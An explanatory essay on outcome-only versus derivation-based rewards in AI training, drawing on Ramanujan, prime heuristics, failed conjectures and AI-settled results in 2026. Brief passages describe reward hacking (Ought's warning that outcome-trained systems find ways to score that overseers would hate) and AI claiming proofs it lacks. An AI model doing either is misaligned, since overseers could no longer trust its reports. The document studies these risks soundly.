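# Should training reward an AI's correct answers when it cannot show how it reached them?

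## The question, with a puzzle Ramanujan answered at once

Developers train language models, the programs behind AI chat assistants, partly by reward, which means scoring each output to make similar outputs more or less likely afterwards. When a problem has a definite answer, the score can depend on that answer alone or on whether the steps leading to it are sound. These two rules score a model differently when it gets the right answer but cannot show a valid way to reach it. Mathematicians have long encountered people who do the same. The most famous is Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who recorded thousands of results, mostly without proof. A small puzzle that a friend read to him in Cambridge illustrates most of the distinctions needed for the argument about AI training.

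### The house in Louvain

The *Strand Magazine*, a London monthly, printed the puzzle in December 1914. Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions* reproduces the original text, in which a villager named William Rogers passes on a story about a long street in the Belgian town of Louvain. The houses on one side of the street are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are more than fifty but fewer than five hundred of them. A man lives in one of these houses, and the numbers of all the houses before his add up to the same total as the numbers of all the houses after it. Rogers says the parson took a pencil and worked out which house it was, but "I don't know how he done it."

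Write n for the number of houses and x for the man's house. The answer is n = 288 and x = 204, and two lines of arithmetic confirm it:

1 + 2 + … + 203 = 203 × 204 / 2 = 20,706

205 + 206 + … + 288 = 84 × 246.5 = 20,706

(The second line has 84 numbers, with an average of 246.5.) Rogers could have done this himself without any idea of the parson's method. The two lines don't rule out another house on another street. One way to do that is to try every permitted length, about 450 in all. Several readers did so with a spreadsheet or program when Quanta Magazine's *Solution* (2016) discussed the puzzle.

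The other way is an argument. The houses to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives 2x² = n(n + 1). Multiply by 4, add 1 to both sides, and the result is

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

which is a case of what mathematicians call Pell's equation. Write a for 2n + 1. Whenever the pair (a, x) solves the equation, so does the larger pair (3a + 8x, a + 3x). The same step also runs backwards, to (3a − 8x, 3x − a), and from any solution with x of at least 1 it lands on a smaller one. Going down must therefore end at a = 1, x = 0, the empty street, and so going up from there misses nothing. The streets that work have 1, 8, 49, 288 and 1,681 houses, and so on without end, with the man living at 1, 6, 35, 204 and 1,189. Only 288 is in the permitted range, though 49 comes close.

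Ramanujan's friend Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, who later became an eminent statistician, found the answer in a few minutes by trial and error. He then read the problem to Ramanujan, who was stirring a pan over the fire. Without working through it aloud, Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction that gave every solution. A continued fraction is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. When Mahalanobis asked how he had found it, Ramanujan replied that the solution was obviously a continued fraction, that he had wondered which one, and that "the answer came to my mind."

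No record of the fraction survives. John Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, guesses that it was 3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)), and Quanta Magazine proposes the same one. Cut off after one term, two terms and so on, it gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204. The top number is 2n + 1, where n is the number of houses, and the bottom number is the house number. In Mahalanobis's own recollection, which IMSc (the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai) reproduces, the puzzle concerned two British officers in Paris, and the first term of the fraction was the answer he had already found, whereas 204 appears only in the fourth value of Butcher's fraction.

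### What a reward would do with such an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training by reward shifts those probabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely copied version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a simple rule scores each attempt by whether its final answer matches the known one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The adjusted scores are about +1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, the question contributes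 nothing to the update.

Most of those tokens belong to the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022 researchers found models solved more problems when prompted to write out steps, even with a phrase as simple as "Let's think step by step", and that training methods soon began to keep the chains that ended in right answers. Such training reinforces the whole text, including any bad steps, whenever the final answer is right. The text is usually easy to read, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns that it is tempting to mistake the text for the process that produced the answer. The text is faithful reasoning only if it is that process, and readability alone does not show that it is.

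DeepSeek's rule is an answer-only reward, also called an "outcome reward". It gave some credit for placing the working between set markers, but none for what the working contained. A derivation reward, or "process reward", scores the steps. The simplest version, used in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) on school mathematics problems, is the number of correct steps divided by the total number of steps. On the Louvain puzzle, an attempt with four sound steps and a slip on the fifth, ending at house 205, would earn 0 from an answer-only reward and 0.8 from this one. A bare "204" would earn full marks from the answer-only reward, but has no steps for the derivation reward to score. Other derivation rewards grade the argument as a whole. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to score proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with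 sound logic and minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

### Correct, checkable, derived, understood

People who argue about these rules often confuse four properties of a conclusion, which leads to mistakes because a conclusion can have any one of them without the others.

A conclusion can be correct but underived, meaning that the model offers no valid chain of steps to it from the information in the problem. Puduppully and colleagues illustrate this with artificial word problems for which a program tracks which quantity depends on which. To count the organs in a manatee, the solver should add its salivary glands to another organ, the ileum. There are 21 glands, and also 21 manatees in each salt marsh, so a solution that adds the manatees instead of the glands gets the right total through an invalid step. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models only on valid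 solutions, then tested them on problems longer than any in training. On the hardest of these, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working.

Deriving an answer does not guarantee that it is correct either. If Rogers garbled the story and the two sums actually differed by one, the parson got the wrong house number even though his algebra was faultless.

Whether an answer can be checked is separate from whether it is correct. The claim that the man lives at 204 on a street of 290 houses is as easy to check as the true one, but it is false, because the house numbers below his add up to 20,706 and those above it to 21,285. Someone who says that it rained in Louvain on 1 March 1200 may well be right, but nobody will ever know. Checkers can also miss errors. The program that Puduppully and colleagues used tests which quantities a step combines but not whether it adds or multiplies them,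 so it can pass a solution whose answer is wrong.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. A computer that tries all 450 streets proves that 204 is the only answer, and anyone can rerun the program, but the output doesn't show why the streets that work are so rare. The equation explains this by showing that each such street must be nearly six times as long as the one before. A child may see that the house has to be well past the middle, because a few large numbers balance many small ones, but be unable to derive anything further.

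### Finding a result and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification", a distinction that seems to fit Ramanujan's fraction. On the usual reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains, the first covers how someone conceives an idea and the second covers what supports it. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that every discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin", but he thought there were rules for developing and testing that thought. The two terms are associated with Hans Reichenbach, who used them in a 1938 book. Many later philosophers concluded that norms applied only to justification, and left discovery to psychologists. Others disagreed, and Reichenbach's own view was more complicated, since he wanted philosophers to reconstruct scientists' thinking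 in a form that logic could assess.

An older disagreement about scientific method underlies this question. Bacon and Newton wanted methods of inquiry that would guarantee their results, while Huygens was content to test a proposition by its consequences, however anyone had arrived at it. Rewarding only the answer follows Huygens. A reward for derivations can apply to the chain of thought, where the model is still searching, which is closer to Bacon and Newton. It can also apply to a proof the model writes afterwards, which leaves the model free to reach the answer by sudden insight. If Ramanujan had dictated the fraction and then spent an hour on Pell's equation, that work would have justified the fraction even though he hadn't found it that way.

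The same gap worries some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* concerns HCH, an imagined overseer built from many people who split every question into smaller ones. An overseer is whoever judges a model's work and decides whether to rely on it. According to the post, explicit verbal reasoning is adequate for verifying Ramanujan's results but probably could not reproduce the intuitions behind them, so this overseer probably could not know everything that a Ramanujan-like AI knows.

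### Now, later or never

How much any of this matters depends on when the overseer can check the answer.

A program can often check an answer immediately, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. A reward based only on the answer then takes almost no computation.

Some answers can be checked only later. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the probabilities of real events using only earlier information, and based the reward on what happened. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, improved by 27%, and the model beat another with seven times as many parameters. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, which stores each forecast with the work behind it and assigns the reward once the outcome is known. Both schemes base the reward only on outcomes,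 so a lucky forecast can get the same reward as a well-reasoned one. Over thousands of forecasts, the luck should largely cancel out.

There are also answers that the overseer can never check. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that built tools for reasoning, lists forecasts over decades, government policy and AI alignment research as examples, and describes collecting outcome data for such tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Whether an answer can be checked depends on the overseer, since a specialist may be able to check what a layman cannot, and may also depend on what comes with the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a checker needs nothing beyond the question and the answer, needs some further piece of context that serves as a certificate, or needs something that no efficient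 checker could supply. A certificate is a short object that lets anyone confirm a claim without knowing how its author found it. The pair 288 and 204 is a certificate that the Louvain puzzle has a solution, but not that the solution is unique.

These situations combine in the awkward cases, where developers train a model on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this works only if success on the training task goes with success on the real one, that link holds when conditions change, and the model's performance also carries over. The alternative is to improve the training signal on the hard tasks directly, for instance by breaking them into parts that people can judge. According to the paper, it is unclear whether existing proposals of this kind work for the research tasks it discusses.

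### The two answers

The case for rewarding correct answers is that once a sound check shows an answer is right, the overseer has what was asked for. Requiring steps only adds a second test that a right answer can fail. The abilities that fail it may be the most valuable ones, those that exceed what anyone can explain. A reward for derivations alone would have given Ramanujan nothing for his fraction. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could find, so they left its reasoning unconstrained. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training a model to be checkable as well as correct can also reduce its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax.

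Those who would require the derivation reply that an answer-only reward reinforces sound reasoning and what Shao and colleagues call "flawed logic or fortunate errors" alike, as long as the answer is correct. Such a reward also can't be used when there is no answer to compare with, as when the task is to prove a theorem. Ought makes the more serious claim that a capable enough system that learns to make its outcomes score well will eventually find ways to do so that its overseers would hate. Rewarding derivations can also produce a strong model. The model that Shao and colleagues trained on graded proofs scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90, though it needed a great deal of computation when answering.

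In practice, developers have mostly rewarded models for their answers. Ought conceded in 2022 that outcome-based training had historically won out in machine learning, as systems trained end to end replaced hand-structured ones for vision and language. In 2026, Puduppully and colleagues found that prominent published recipes for reasoning models based rewards primarily on outcomes and gave no feedback on individual steps.

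## How far an unproved claim can be trusted

Anyone who acts on a conclusion that hasn't been derived is assuming that conclusions of that kind are usually right. Mathematics is a good place to test this assumption, because mathematicians publish claims they can't prove, support them with partial evidence, and then someone proves or disproves them, sometimes a century later. Some of these claims have held up very well, while others turned out to be false after passing hundreds of millions of checks.

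### Twin primes, by pretending that primes are random

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The best-known prediction of how many there are rests on a heuristic argument, which makes a claim likely without proving it.

Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is roughly one in 14. Primes are not random, but suppose each number t were prime with probability 1/ln t, independently of all the others. Then t and t + 2 would both be prime with probability 1/(ln t)². Adding this up over every t from 2 to x gives the expected number of twin pairs:

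∫₂ˣ dt/(ln t)²

For x = 10 billion, this comes to about 20.8 million pairs. The true number is 27,412,679, so the first guess is about a quarter too low.

The mistake is that t and t + 2 are not independent. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but t and t + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Division by 3 works in the other direction. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whereas t and t + 2 both avoid it only when t leaves a remainder of 2, which happens a third of the time. The estimate must therefore shrink by a factor of (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of

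(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)²

which is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and ever closer to 1 after that. All the factors together, including the 2, multiply to about 1.3203. The Cambridge mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the corrected formula in 1923. PrimePages' *Twin Primes* compares it with the real counts, and the table adds the first guess.

| Pairs up to | First guess | Corrected | Actual |
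|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 100 million | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10 billion | 20,761,135 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

The agreement continues much further. Nicely (1999), in *Enumeration to 1.6e15 of the twin primes and Brun's constant*, counted 1,177,209,242,304 pairs up to 10¹⁵, and the formula falls short by 750,443, less than one part in a million. From 10,000 upwards, the formula's error is smaller than the square root of the count at every entry in Nicely's table, about what one would expect if coin tosses decided which numbers are prime. Nicely ran every calculation twice on separate machines and caught more than fifty errors, mostly from faulty memory chips, in addition to those caused by a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor.

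None of this proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, and the method is easy to misuse. Without corrections, it also predicts about 20.8 million pairs of consecutive numbers below 10 billion that are both prime. There is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. That mistake is obvious, but nothing in the random model shows when a correction is missing. Harald Cramér proposed the model for questions about matters such as the number of primes in short intervals. Nearly half a century later, in 1985, Helmut Maier proved that its predictions fail for some of those intervals.

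### Ramanujan's hits and misses

Hardy and Littlewood could at least write down the reasoning behind their formula, but Ramanujan often couldn't do that for his results. Hardy, who had brought him to Cambridge, wrote in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (1921) that Ramanujan reached all of them by "a process of mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could give no coherent account of it.

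Most of Ramanujan's unproved results were right. His first letter to Hardy, in January 1913, listed more than 120 results with almost no proofs. Wolfram, in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, tried the formulas on a computer and found essentially all of them correct. Berndt (1985), in *Ramanujan's Notebooks*, checked a larger sample from the notebooks Ramanujan kept before leaving India. He went through the 759 results in the first nine chapters of the second notebook and gave a proof or a reference for all but a few, which he couldn't interpret. He found many small slips but very few serious errors, and called Ramanujan's accuracy "amazing". Some theorems that looked false turned out to be true once Berndt had worked out the notation.

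Ramanujan's arguments were much less reliable than his conclusions. For one deep formula in the third chapter, he sketched a proof that isn't valid for any of the examples he gave, but the formula is correct. Berndt thinks that Ramanujan would have recorded far fewer theorems if he had felt obliged to prove them by the standards of his time.

The biggest exception was the distribution of primes, the subject Ramanujan considered most important. In his obituary of Ramanujan, Hardy called the work he did on it in India "definitely wrong". The main terms of Ramanujan's formulas were right, but he thought the formulas were far more accurate than they are.

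The reason lies in the Riemann zeta function. Riemann found in 1859 that the exact count of primes up to x is a smooth curve plus an endless series of waves, and that each wave comes from a complex number at which the zeta function equals zero. Ramanujan knew almost nothing about functions of complex numbers. Hardy described Ramanujan's theory as what the subject might be "if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros", in which case there would be no waves. *Ramanujan’s Theory of Prime Numbers* traces some of Ramanujan's overconfidence to the assumption that there were no such zeros.

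Checking Ramanujan's formula for the number of primes against actual counts wouldn't have shown him his mistake. The formula is essentially Riemann's without the oscillating terms, and at one billion, where the true count is 50,847,534, it is off by only 79.

Ramanujan's confidence wasn't much of a guide either. When Hardy replied that some of the results in his first letter were already known, Ramanujan was pleased, because this showed they were true even though he might be standing on a "slender basis". Wolfram takes this to mean that he hadn't been sure of them. But when Ramanujan was told that his formula for the primes was wrong, he answered in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*, in April 1913, that he disagreed and that any terms he had left out would be very small.

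Hardy trusted Ramanujan's unproved claims on some subjects and not on others. In a later letter, *Hardy to Ramanujan*, he warned that the theory of primes was "full of pitfalls", but said he had no reason to doubt the work on continued fractions and elliptic functions. One likely explanation for the difference is the feedback Ramanujan got. If someone claims that a continued fraction equals a certain number, a few minutes of arithmetic will usually expose a mistake in the first few decimals. A mistake in a claim about how fast an error grows as x goes to infinity can go undetected however much arithmetic is done. Ramanujan had spent years working on claims of the first sort and finding his mistakes by calculating on his slate, but the second sort required theory he had never seen.

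A wrong result could still be valuable. Ramanujan's first letter to Hardy included a formula for the coefficients of a series. Hardy called the formula "quite untrue" but extremely interesting, and later said that it had led to all their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

### Conjectures that passed every test

Tables of primes misled others besides Ramanujan. The random model's estimate for the number of primes up to x is the logarithmic integral li(x), essentially the sum of 1/ln t over all t up to x. This estimate is slightly too high in every table ever computed. At one billion it is 1,701 too high, and Jan Büthe has shown that it stays above the true count, π(x), up to 10¹⁹. Yet Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) < li(x) fails infinitely often. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson calculated in 2000 that the first failure is probably near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶, far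 too large for any direct count to reach. Nicely cites this case as a warning about his own error estimates, although more than ten billion comparisons had supported them.

George Pólya suggested in 1919 that, for any x of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this fails for some x, and the smallest such x is 906,150,257.

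The Mertens conjecture, a similar case, concerns a running total in which each whole number counts as +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if any prime repeats. Franz Mertens, who had tabulated the total up to 10,000, proposed in 1897 that for every x above 1, the size of the total up to x is less than √x. Computer checks have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that the total must exceed 1.06√x at some point, though they didn't identify where. Two years later, János Pintz showed that the conjecture fails somewhere below e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴).

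All three conjectures rested mainly on tables, and there were reasons to doubt them that the tables didn't show. If the plus and minus signs in the last two behaved like coin tosses, their running total would be certain to keep changing sign, which contradicts Pólya, and certain to exceed √x eventually, which contradicts Mertens. So the kind of reasoning that worked for twin primes would have given the right answer for both. In 1942, Albert Ingham had also given a more technical reason to doubt these two conjectures.

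Riemann's waves explain why π(x) stays below li(x) for so long. In effect, li(x) also counts the square of each prime as half a prime, so it starts out too high, and the waves are usually too small to close the gap. Using unproved but standard assumptions, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994 that π(x) exceeds li(x) for only about one x in four million, measured on a logarithmic scale. Nobody could have learned any of this by confirming the inequality for a billion more values of x.

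### Expert belief and the results of 2026

Experts consider more than the data in tables, so their collective judgement may be more reliable. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures within a few months, which provided an unusual test of that judgement.

The clearest upset was the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved this false. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof and their reactions to the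 result. Noga Alon describes the conjecture as the common belief. Thomas Bloom thinks most people who worked on it were probably trying to prove it, since Erdős had always maintained that it was true and nobody had improved on his grid.

Timothy Gowers says he never thought of trying to disprove the unit distance conjecture. It implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances must occur among n points, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved. Gowers took their result as a sign that the stronger conjecture would eventually be proved too. But a true consequence is only modest evidence for the statement that implies it, and the unit distance conjecture turned out to be false.

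Some technical evidence was also misleading. Erdős's grid comes from a number system built from the whole numbers and the square root of −1, so an obvious next step is to try a different system. Will Sawin explains that any single system gives Erdős's bound again, which suggests that the choice makes no difference. The new proof uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and considered letting the complexity grow in this way, but he found it "very scary" and made no progress. Experiments with actual points would not have helped, because in the shorter proof the number of pairs grows like n to the power 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, and with that exponent the new arrangements overtake the grid only when n is too large to write out.

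In July, an AI-generated counterexample showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map can be reversed in the neighbourhood of every point, then it can be reversed everywhere. This result was less surprising. Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book, *Single Digits*, which says that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions but suspected that it was false in higher ones. The counterexample left the two-dimensional case open.

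Two other conjectures turned out to be true. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which fixing one variable determines each variable linked to it. According to the conjecture, no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which nearly every constraint can hold at once from those in which hardly any can, unless every problem in the large class NP has an efficient solution. Opinion had been divided, with doubters encouraged by a surprisingly fast algorithm for such puzzles that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found in 2010, and believers by a proof of a weaker version in 2018.

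A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis says that all the complex zeros behind Riemann's waves lie on one line, which keeps the waves as small as they can be. Most number theorists had expected it to be true, and computers had checked trillions of zeros. But Littlewood, who knew well how weak such evidence can be, wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false.

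In these four cases, the experts were clearly wrong once, clearly right once, correct in a suspicion once and divided once. Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and the conjectures that AI settled first are not a fair sample of what mathematicians believe, because those with easy proofs had already been proved. Searching for counterexamples also seems to suit AI especially well. In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Gowers says he was relieved to hear that the result was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This approach favours problems that experts had neglected because they were sure of the answer.

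The accounts of what people believed also have a weakness, because most contributors described their expectations after hearing the result. Erdős is an exception, since in the 1980s he offered $300 for a proof or disproof and wrote that the bound would be very difficult to prove *if* true.

AI proof claims are subject to a selection effect too. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the same collection that a successful disproof doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

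Published proofs by humans can mislead as well. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling its points with triples of complex numbers. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that an influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure could exist, which may be one reason nobody had found it.

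### A counterexample anyone can check

A month earlier, Alpöge had announced the Jacobian counterexample, which he found with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. It is about as clean an example of a certificate as one could ask for. The whole thing is short enough to fit in a social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes. It is a map that turns three numbers x, y and z into three others. With u = 1 + xy, they are:

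u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives u = 1 and the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The input x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2 gives u = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. The first coordinate of its output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). The map isn't reversible, because all three inputs give the same output.

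The remaining step is to check that the map is reversible near every point. This holds if the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume at each point, is never zero. Here it is −2 everywhere, which a patient student could confirm with ordinary calculus. Proof-checking programs confirmed it almost at once. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had verified the result in the proof language Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it separately in another system, Isabelle.

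It is much harder to see where the formulas came from. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map like this could have had well over a thousand nonconstant terms. They all cancel, even though there are far fewer coefficients to adjust than terms to remove. A blind search would have been very unlikely to find this map.

Mathematicians have since found a partial explanation, which Tao sets out. Multiplying a linear expression such as az + bw by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic parts have no root in common, it stays clear which root belongs to which part when the cubic changes slightly, so the multiplication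 can be reversed locally. This gives a map with the right properties, but on a curved space with too many dimensions. Restricting the map to a suitable slice reduces the dimensions to three, and the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can confirm this last step by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, though not the numbers in front of them.

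An overseer who wanted only to know whether the conjecture was false would not have needed any of this. But disproofs don't always come with such a certificate. The disproof of the Mertens conjecture does not identify a number at which the conjecture fails, and checking the unit distance result takes a graduate course in algebraic number theory. The paper on the six-dimensional sphere was nearly 100 pages long, and the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check."

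### Two theories of belief without proof

When a mathematical claim has neither a proof nor a certificate, it would help to know how strongly to believe it. Ordinary probability theory is of little use because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. This leaves no room for doubt about a provable statement that has not yet been proved. Two theories try to allow for that doubt.

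*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) proposed the first. It imagines a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price, between $0 and $1, is the market's degree of belief. A slow, systematic process proves theorems one after another while trading goes on. The traders are all the betting strategies that a reasonably fast computer program could carry out. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

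This condition constrains prices even before anyone has proved the statements being priced. Suppose a program quickly produces one true statement after another, each provable, but with proofs that become hopelessly long. If the market kept pricing these statements at 60 cents, a trader could buy every one and eventually gain 40 cents on each, with no limit on the total profit. The prices must therefore rise towards $1 without waiting for the proofs. Another example is the series of statements that the 10th digit of π is 7, that the 100th is 7, that the 1,000th is 7, and so on. If no fast program can find a pattern in these digits, the price of each statement must settle near 10 cents until somebody calculates the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists by describing an algorithm that computes the prices.

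Logical induction explains why someone might reasonably trust a source of unproved claims that keeps being right, as Hardy trusted Ramanujan on continued fractions. But its guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor could have assigned a 99% probability to the Mertens conjecture, which is false, for a thousand years without violating them. The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical.

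*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, starts instead from the reasons for a particular claim. It concerns the main step in the twin prime argument. If you know the averages of two quantities but have no information about how they are related, you estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages. If you then notice a relationship, such as that t + 2 is odd exactly when t is, you revise the estimate.

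"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" seeks a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns an estimate. A new argument can move the estimate up or down, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever else anyone discovers. The paper lists properties that a sensible estimator should have, including that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. It identifies no procedure that has all of these properties, and it leaves open whether any estimator could accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

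The twin primes show why that is difficult. Someone who supplies only the correction for the prime 2 doubles the first guess, from 20.8 million pairs below 10 billion to 41.5 million. The correction is valid, but the new estimate is about twice as far from the truth as the old one. The estimate comes back down to 27.4 million only if someone also supplies the corrections for 3, 5, 7 and the rest of the primes.

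## The 1993-94 dispute over credit for unproved mathematics

Even when an unproved claim is almost certainly true, mathematicians have to decide how much credit to give the person who made it and how much to reserve for whoever proves it. Credit tends to bring jobs, prizes and students, so the rule for dividing it works much like a reward. Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, proposed a stricter rule in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), an article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Nine months later the *Bulletin* printed replies from fifteen mathematicians and physicists, a rejoinder, and an essay by William Thurston, whose work the article had criticised.

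Theoretical physicists, above all Edward Witten, prompted the dispute with a wave of work that used arguments from quantum field theory to predict facts about knots and curved spaces. String theory had given these physicists few predictions that a laboratory could test, but mathematicians could test their mathematical claims by trying to prove them. Jaffe and Quinn thought proof played the same role in mathematics as experiment did in physics. They wanted to make room for the speculative work, which they called "theoretical mathematics", a name many readers disliked. They wrote that open conjectures such as André Weil's had guided whole fields, and that the main credit had clearly gone to whoever found the proof.

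### How a claim can empty a field

Jaffe and Quinn worried about mathematicians presenting speculation as established fact. They listed four problems. Speculation goes wrong when it gets too far ahead of the proofs that would correct it. Readers can't tell which results are safe to build on. Students copy the glamorous style without the technical background behind it. And a speculator who claims full credit often leaves what they called a "dead area".

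A dead area can develop when a famous mathematician announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof, and colleagues believe it and name it after the mathematician. Suppose a real proof would take someone else two years to write. Mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result, so that person would get credit only for filling in the details of another person's theorem. If the famous mathematician had called it a conjecture, the same work would have counted as proving it, which can make a career. Able people therefore choose other problems, and the gap stays open. Anyone who wants to build on the theorem has to trust it or do the unrewarded work first. According to Jaffe and Quinn, the missing proof usually arrives much later, from people who developed the necessary techniques on other topics where credit was still available.

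They proposed dividing the credit differently. Authors would either give complete proofs or say plainly that the work was incomplete, in which case "a major share of credit" would go to the rigorous work that validated it. Speculative papers would use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", ideally with a warning in the title so that it would also appear in citations. Journals would stop publishing short announcements of results, except as summaries of full papers that had already passed review.

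### Looking for dead areas

The case that best fits the mechanism comes from Jaffe's career. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos, two respected mathematicians in Moscow, announced that they had shown that phase transitions, abrupt changes of state like the freezing of water, occur in quantum field theory. Jaffe was working on the same problem with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. Two years later, when no proof had come from Moscow, the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. The bibliography of *Phase transitions in P(φ)₂ quantum fields* (Glimm, Jaffe and Spencer, 1976) dates the first to 1975. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

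So a claim without a proof seems to have delayed capable rivals for about two years. Some of that delay may have had more to do with the Cold War than with credit. An obituary, *Roland L. Dobrushin 1929–1995*, says there was no e-mail or fax between East and West then and Western visitors were rare, so Jaffe couldn't easily have asked how the proof was going. The proposed labels might not have helped either, if Dobrushin and Minlos believed they had a proof.

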